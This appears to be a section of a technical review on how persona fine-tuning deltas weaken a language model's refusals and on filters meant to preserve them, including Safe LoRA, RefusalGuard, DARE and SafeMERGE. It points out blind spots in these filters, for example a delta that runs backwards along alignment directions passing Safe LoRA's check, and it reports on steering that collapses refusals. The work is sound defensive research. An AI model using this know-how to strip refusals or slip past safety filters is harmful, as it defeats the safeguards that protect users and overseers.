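The expected squared length of the delta grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p). The length grows to about 1.4 times its original value at p = 0.5 and about 3.2 times at p = 0.9.

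Let gᵢ be the increase in a model's refusal margin per unit increase in weight i. For a small delta, the margin changes by the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all weights. DARE preserves the expected value of each δᵢ, so it also preserves the expected value of this sum. If the full delta lowers the margin by 2, the sparsified delta should also lower it by 2 on average.

A particular random draw will do a little better or worse, with a variance of

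p/(1 − p) × Σ gᵢ²δᵢ²

In a large model, the random variation mostly averages out. If a million entries each lowered the margin by the same tiny amount, the typical deviation at p = 0.5 would be a thousandth of the total effect. This is also why DARE can discard half a delta without destroying the trait.

DARE could make capability slightly worse. Under the quadratic approximation used above for scaling, it adds an expected loss of ½ × p/(1 − p) × Σ Hᵢᵢδᵢ², which is never negative at a minimum of the loss. The factor p/(1 − p) is 1 at p = 0.5 but 99 at p = 0.99, so dropping 99% of the delta's entries should do much more harm than dropping half of them.

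Task scores fit that last prediction. *DARE the Extreme* (2024) reports that dropping 99% of the delta entries of BERT, a small language model, cut its score on the grammar test CoLA from 56.24 to 4.25. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the score fell from 90.25 to 51.00, about chance. Replacing the factor 1/(1 − p) with a tuned one recovered much of the loss. A factor smaller than 1/(1 − p) reduces the noise but also shrinks the expected delta, so part of the recovery may come from simply scaling the delta down.

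These tests don't measure refusal, but a direct test would need little compute. One could apply ten random masks at p = 0.5 to a persona delta known to weaken refusals, then compare the refusal rates with that of the full delta at the same scale. The derivation predicts little difference.

Such a test must keep the rescaling step. Without it, each entry shrinks on average to (1 − p)δᵢ, so dropping half the entries is roughly the same as halving the delta's scale. Any refusals that came back would be due to the smaller scale.

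### Better trait control, but no measure of harm

Sun and colleagues tried DARE with a drop rate of 0.5 and TIES with a trimming rate of 0.7 on merges of five Big Five deltas. The table shows the correlation between each delta's scale and the resulting trait score on Llama.

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 0.548 | 0.694 | 0.686 | 0.525 | 0.420 | 0.575 |
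| Addition with DARE | 0.547 | 0.772 | 0.712 | 0.641 | 0.560 | 0.646 |
| TIES | 0.515 | 0.703 | 0.678 | 0.542 | 0.448 | 0.577 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.558 | 0.730 | 0.699 | 0.593 | 0.535 | 0.623 |

DARE helped most with neuroticism and agreeableness and did not help with openness. On Qwen, it raised the mean from 0.548 to 0.613. TIES alone made almost no difference. All four methods gave less control than a prompt describing the five traits, which reached 0.834.

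DARE is usually said to help because deltas interfere less when fewer of their entries fall on the same weight. But DARE doesn't change the expected sum of the deltas, so this can't fully explain the benefit if the model responds linearly. The benefit must come from nonlinear effects or partly from chance. If each correlation covers all 128 merged models, a value of 0.6 has a standard error of nearly 0.06, though averaging over five traits reduces this error and the gain appeared on both models.

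Higher correlations mean a developer can set five traits more precisely. They don't measure arithmetic or refusals, and a model could follow its trait settings perfectly while agreeing to write malware.

A much larger comparison gives little reason to expect more from elaborate merging. Hitit and colleagues collected twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights. They merged random subsets of two to twelve versions using six methods and tested the results on 16 benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. Only task arithmetic, which simply adds the deltas, reliably improved performance, and its gains were limited. TIES and three methods that work on the main directions of each weight matrix typically did not notably improve performance.

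This comparison leaves out DARE and refusals, and its settings probably limit how large an effect TIES can show. Hitit and colleagues kept only the largest 10% of each delta's entries and multiplied the merge by 0.1. By their formula, an entry that survives a merge of two deltas is added at one twentieth of its trained size, so the model barely changes and can hardly gain or lose much. They also asked whether merging could improve a model's general ability, whereas a persona developer only needs to preserve it.

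### Choosing entries by their effect on refusals

The size of a weight change is a poor guide to the harm it does. The next table continues the example with the first delta. Suppose that a one-unit increase in each of the six weights changes the refusal margin by 0.5, 1, −2, 0.5, 1 and 3, respectively, and the trait score by 2, −1, 1, −1, 1 and 0.

| | Change in trait | Change in refusal margin |
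|---|---|---|
| Full delta | 1.50 | −1.4 |
| Half the delta | 0.75 | −0.7 |
| DARE, on average | 1.50 | −1.4 |
| Largest three entries only | 1.10 | −1.3 |
| Entries 3 and 6 removed | 1.20 | +0.1 |

Trimming keeps the two entries that cause most of the damage to the refusal margin, because they are large. Removing those two entries keeps 80% of the trait and restores the whole refusal margin. The example favors the filter, since entry 6 has no effect on the trait. If the same entries produced both the trait and the damage, removing them would remove both.

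Two methods identify harmful parameters after fine-tuning. *Antidote* (2024) uses importance scores from research on shrinking models to find the parameters that matter most for harmful output, then sets them to zero. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2024) removes only entries of the delta, which returns those weights to their values in the safety-trained model. Removing only the delta seems safer for a persona, because setting a whole weight to zero also discards what the instruct model had learned there.

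The approach would be most useful if refusals depended on few weights. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) cites several studies in which pruning 1% to 5% of a model's neurons badly weakened safety with little effect on general capability. A small share of a persona delta's entries might therefore cause most of its damage. But a filter that missed a few important neurons could then leave most of that damage in place.

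Bhardwaj and colleagues' safety vectors, also from 2024, leave the fine-tuned delta whole and add a second delta that points towards safer behaviour:

θ_new = θ_instruct + δ + γs

Here s is the safety vector and γ is its scale. Adding s raises the refusal margin whether or not the persona caused the loss, so it can repair refusals without requiring us to find the harmful entries. For the same reason, it could make the model over-refuse, and it might weaken a persona whose trait points away from s.

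### Safe LoRA keeps what resembles alignment

Safe LoRA, another method from 2024, works on a finished adapter and needs no training data. For each layer, it subtracts the weights of the raw pre-trained model from those of the instruct model:

V = W_instruct − W_base

Safe LoRA then projects the adapter's delta, ΔW, onto the directions in V. In *SafeCOMM*'s (2025) description of the method, C is the projection matrix and ρ is the cosine similarity between ΔW and its projection, CΔW. If ρ falls below a threshold τ, Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise it leaves the layer unchanged.

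Suppose V contains a single direction, (0.8, 0.6), and the delta is (1, −0.5). The delta's component along that direction is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.5, so its projection is (0.4, 0.3). The cosine between the projection and the original delta is about 0.45, so the projection replaces the delta if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.4.

The cosine cannot detect a delta that moves backwards along the alignment direction. A delta of (−0.8, −0.6), for example, would exactly reverse that direction, but it lies entirely within V, so the projection leaves it unchanged, ρ equals 1, and it passes any threshold. Safe LoRA therefore relies on the assumption that deltas weaken safety by moving outside the directions of alignment training.

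The projection may also work partly by scaling the adapter down. A real V has thousands of columns, and if they spanned the whole space, an exact projection would change nothing. To have an effect, C must favour V's strongest directions and shrink the others. A fair test would therefore compare Safe LoRA with the same adapter at a lower scale.

V also contains everything else the model learned in post-training. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) suggests that this is why a Safe LoRA projection can preserve a model's usefulness. Projecting a user's adapter onto the directions of a second adapter trained only for safety removed most of the original update and severely damaged task performance, so defining safety more narrowly doesn't necessarily make the projection better.

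### Safe LoRA's results vary by model and task

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested Safe LoRA on four instruct models and four tasks with checkable answers, including Science10k, a set of science questions with reasoning, and BoolQ, which consists of true-or-false questions about a passage. For each combination of model and task, they trained adapters with four settings for five passes through the data. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to count harmful replies to 1,840 unsafe prompts.

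The table shows the most accurate version of each method on the two 8-billion-parameter models. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful replies, both as percentages.

| | Llama, ordinary LoRA | Llama, Safe LoRA | Qwen, ordinary LoRA | Qwen, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.5, 6.9 | 67.8, 3.2 | 76.8, 7.0 | 81.6, 5.9 |
| Science10k | 74.1, 3.6 | 69.9, 6.7 | 77.7, 5.7 | 75.9, 9.7 |
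| ARC | 85.6, 6.5 | 85.6, 5.2 | 91.0, 35.8 | 91.8, 18.6 |
| BoolQ | 90.8, 7.8 | 90.7, 10.0 | 91.3, 7.1 | 90.9, 8.2 |

Across all four models, Safe LoRA lowered the share of harmful replies in 11 of 16 comparisons and raised it in five. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues picked the safest Safe LoRA version in each case, it was safer than ordinary LoRA in 15 of 16. That comparison favors Safe LoRA, because they still picked the ordinary LoRA version for its accuracy. Picking the safest version can also greatly reduce accuracy. On GSM8K, the safest Llama version gave harmful replies to 2.5% of prompts instead of 3.2% but lost 18 points of accuracy.

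The high ARC figures for Qwen need caution because training on one-letter answers can make a model give one-letter replies to safety prompts, and Llama Guard rated many such replies from the smaller Qwen model as unsafe. Training a persona on very short or odd replies could lead to similar misratings. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity, or how poorly another language model predicts the text, alongside any safety score.

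Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found no benefit from Safe LoRA when they tuned Llama-3-8B on harmless commonsense questions. Compared with ordinary LoRA, Safe LoRA raised the rate of harmful replies to AdvBench requests from 2.88% to 3.46% and lowered mean accuracy on seven tasks from 76.4% to 73.3%. When they made a tenth of the training data harmful, Safe LoRA lowered the rate of harmful replies from 55.2% to 41.0% without reducing accuracy.

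Of the refusal filters described here, only Safe LoRA has been tested on personas. In Zhao and colleagues' role-play experiments, it raised Llama's mean refusal rate by less than two points over ordinary LoRA. Role-play data contains few openly harmful replies, so this small effect is more consistent with the results on harmless data than with those on poisoned data.

### Refusals share attention heads with other functions

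A filter can separate a trait from refusals only if the model handles them in at least partly different places. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for overlap in Llama-3-8B's attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one word to another. They disabled one head at a time and measured how much the log-probability of a false answer fell relative to that of a true one. They counted a head as a hallucination head if it mainly supported the false answer. They found refusal heads similarly, by comparing refusals with harmful replies.

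Some heads belonged to both groups. Suppressing the 20 heads with the most overlap made the model far more likely to comply with harmful requests. The comparison was with the intact model, so it doesn't show whether suppressing 20 other heads would have had some of the same effect.

Their steering experiment shows how the overlap could affect a delta. They trained a rank-1 adapter on wrong answers to TruthfulQA to get a hallucination direction, then steered the model away from that direction by increasing amounts. The table gives percentages, with harmful replies in the first two rows. StrongReject is another set of harmful requests.

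| Amount moved away from hallucination | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 27.9 | 68.7 | 74.8 |
| StrongReject | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 40.9 | 61.3 | 66.5 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 14.4 | 13.8 | 15.6 | 20.2 | 23.0 | 26.1 |

The model became more truthful and much less safe. Refusals barely changed up to an amount of 2 and then collapsed, so a developer who stopped testing at 2 would have thought the direction was harmless. The invented refusal curves in the discussion of scaling have a similar shape.

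Shared heads could explain this, or the direction could make the model more willing to commit to any answer, which would help on TruthfulQA and hurt on AdvBench. Either way, a persona that makes a model more forthcoming could weaken refusals even if the persona has no hostile traits.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose separating the overlapping functions with a sparse autoencoder. They use it to find features that signal refusal but not hallucination, then remove from every training update g its projection onto the refusal features:

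g′ = g − Π(g)

With the new method, the model trained on harmless commonsense data gave harmful replies to 0.58% of AdvBench prompts and had a mean accuracy of 75.1%. With the poisoned data, the figures were 4.0% and 73.6%. Safe LoRA did worse on safety in both cases, but the comparison is uneven because the new method used 200 harmful prompts that Safe LoRA doesn't need. The new method also acts during training, so it can't clean an existing delta.

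### RefusalGuard keeps updates away from refusal directions

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, also protect refusals during training. They start from evidence that several directions in a model's hidden states control refusal. The non-negative combinations of these directions form a cone, and harmful requests normally push the hidden state towards it. The method finds the directions once, in the original instruct model, and stores them as the columns of a matrix B.

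RefusalGuard freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to its hidden states. If an edit changes a hidden state from h to h′, the training loss gains a penalty proportional to

‖BBᵀ(h′ − h)‖²

BBᵀ picks out the part of the change that lies along the refusal directions, which leaves the edit unrestricted in all other directions. This is nearly the reverse of Safe LoRA, which keeps changes inside the alignment directions and discards those outside. The two methods don't strictly contradict each other, because one defines its directions from weights and the other from activations. But a developer told to "project onto the safe subspace" needs to know whether that means keeping changes along the marked directions or avoiding them.

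The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as percentages. OpenOrca is a general instruction dataset. Task accuracy is measured on the dataset in the first column, except in the last row, which uses GSM8K.

| Training data | Harmful compliance on AdvBench: LoRA | Harmful compliance on AdvBench: RefusalGuard | Task accuracy: LoRA | Task accuracy: RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.0 | 3.5 | 81.0 | 79.3 |
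| MedQA | 35.0 | 4.0 | 79.2 | 77.5 |
| OpenOrca | 37.0 | 4.8 | 82.7 | 80.4 |
| Ten harmful examples | 70.5 | 0.9 | 76.0 | 67.0 |

On harmless data, RefusalGuard appears to prevent most of the safety loss while lowering accuracy by about two points. Part of the difference from LoRA may come from editing hidden states instead of weights. The paper controls for this by testing hidden-state edits with and without the penalty. Without it, the model complied with 41% of harmful requests. A moderate penalty reduced this to 12% and lowered the task score only from 78.1% to 77.2%.

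Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. After training on the ten harmful examples, the protected Llama refused 99% of AdvBench requests, yet 21% of its replies received the maximum or near-maximum harmfulness rating. A refusal shouldn't get that rating, so perhaps the judge rated some requests instead of the replies. On GSM8K, exact match is higher than accuracy, although Asif and Amiri describe it as the stricter measure. It would be worth replicating the results independently before relying on the size of these gains.

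RefusalGuard includes no persona tests, and a developer couldn't apply it directly to a finished delta because it edits hidden states instead of producing new weights. A developer could train a persona with it, but the penalty might interfere with characters that refuse in unusual ways, if their style also moves the hidden state along the refusal directions.

### Projecting a finished persona delta

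The same geometry suggests a filter for existing deltas. For a weight matrix whose output goes straight into the hidden state, one could use

δ′ = (I − BBᵀ)δ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. Whatever the input, δ′ adds nothing along the refusal directions. Yet the delta could still stop an earlier layer from recognising a request as harmful, and the refusal directions would then never become active.

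A second filter would act on the input side. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) describes the goal of safe fine-tuning as learning a task while keeping the model's outputs on harmful prompts almost unchanged. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span a layer's inputs on harmful prompts, the delta

δ″ = δ(I − UUᵀ)

has no effect on those inputs. The persona would vanish when a user asked for something harmful, and the refusal would come in the instruct model's own voice. A poetic character would lose its poetic refusals, which seems a modest price. The greater difficulty is that harmful and harmless requests share grammar, vocabulary and subject matter. A U that covered every harmful input might erase the persona everywhere, while a smaller one would miss disguised requests.

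Neither formula has been tested on a persona delta here. A small experiment in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) shows how such a test might work. It takes the difference between two adapters in each layer as a conflict direction, removes that direction from one adapter, and then merges the two. The control removes a random direction instead. Removing the conflict direction could improve accuracy or reduce the unwanted reasoning text more than the control did, though this was a toy setting that didn't involve refusals. For a persona delta, the random control would show whether a filter restores refusals because it removes the right direction or merely because it makes the delta smaller.

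SafeMERGE, which *SafeCOMM* also describes, changes a layer's delta only when the layer fails Safe LoRA's cosine test. It replaces the delta with a weighted average of that delta and one from a model known to be safe, so it doesn't have to choose a direction to delete. The persona stays intact in the other layers. Like Safe LoRA, SafeMERGE would miss a delta that runs backwards along the alignment directions, because that delta would pass the test.

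### Personality subnetworks

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, dispense with fine-tuning altogether. They argue that a model already contains many personas and that switching off the right weights brings one out. They run a small set of in-character examples through the model and score each weight by its size multiplied by the average activity of its input:

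score = |w| × average |h|

For each output of a layer, the method keeps the highest-scoring weights and sets the rest to zero. A contrastive version compares two opposite personas and favours weights whose inputs differ between them.

The masks worked better than prompts in these tests. On a set of questions about seeking power, the contrastive masks raised Llama-3-8B's agreement with the target persona to as much as 60.5%, compared with 45.5% for a prompt and 69.5% for fine-tuning. For Myers-Briggs types, one pruning method had its highest success rate, 75%, when it removed 60% of the weights. The other peaked at 68.75% when it removed 40% of the weights, and fell to 43.75% when it removed 60%. These success rates are all multiples of 1/16, so they are probably the share of the 16 types on which a method succeeded, and a difference of three types would change a score by about 19 points.

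A sparse model doesn't mean a small delta. If M contains 1 for each weight kept and 0 for each weight removed, masking is the same as adding

δ = −(1 − M) ⊙ θ

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. With 60% of the weights removed, 60% of the delta's entries in those layers are nonzero. If the weights followed a bell curve and the mask removed the smallest, the delta would be about 36% as long as the weights themselves. Ye and colleagues also describe a soft version that multiplies the unwanted weights by γ instead of zero, which is this same delta at a scale of 1 − γ.

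Most of the change is not specific to the persona. The pruning masks for introverts and extraverts differ in only 1.34% of their entries on average, and those for practical and abstract types differ in 0.75%. Nearly all of what the pruning removes is therefore the same for opposite personas, and so is nearly all of any damage it does. A mask computed from neutral text would be a useful control.

The reported capability loss is small. MMLU fell from 37.8% to between 36.2% and 36.9%, and HellaSwag fell from 67.5% to between 65.3% and 66.8%. But the 37.8% baseline is far below the 66.7% MMLU score that the Llama team reports for the pre-trained 8-billion-weight model. This suggests that the test setup kept the model from showing much of its knowledge, which left its score less room to fall. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, also warns that pruning on this scale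 could harm fluency, factual recall or reasoning in ways that coarse benchmarks miss.

Refusals are a greater worry, and the main experiments don't test them. The method ranks weights by their activity on in-character examples, which presumably include few harmful requests. Weights used mainly to detect harmful requests would therefore score low, and the mask could remove them along with the useless ones. Adding harmful requests and their refusals to the examples might protect those weights. Without that step, persona subnetworks save computation but have no obvious safety advantage over a fine-tuned delta.
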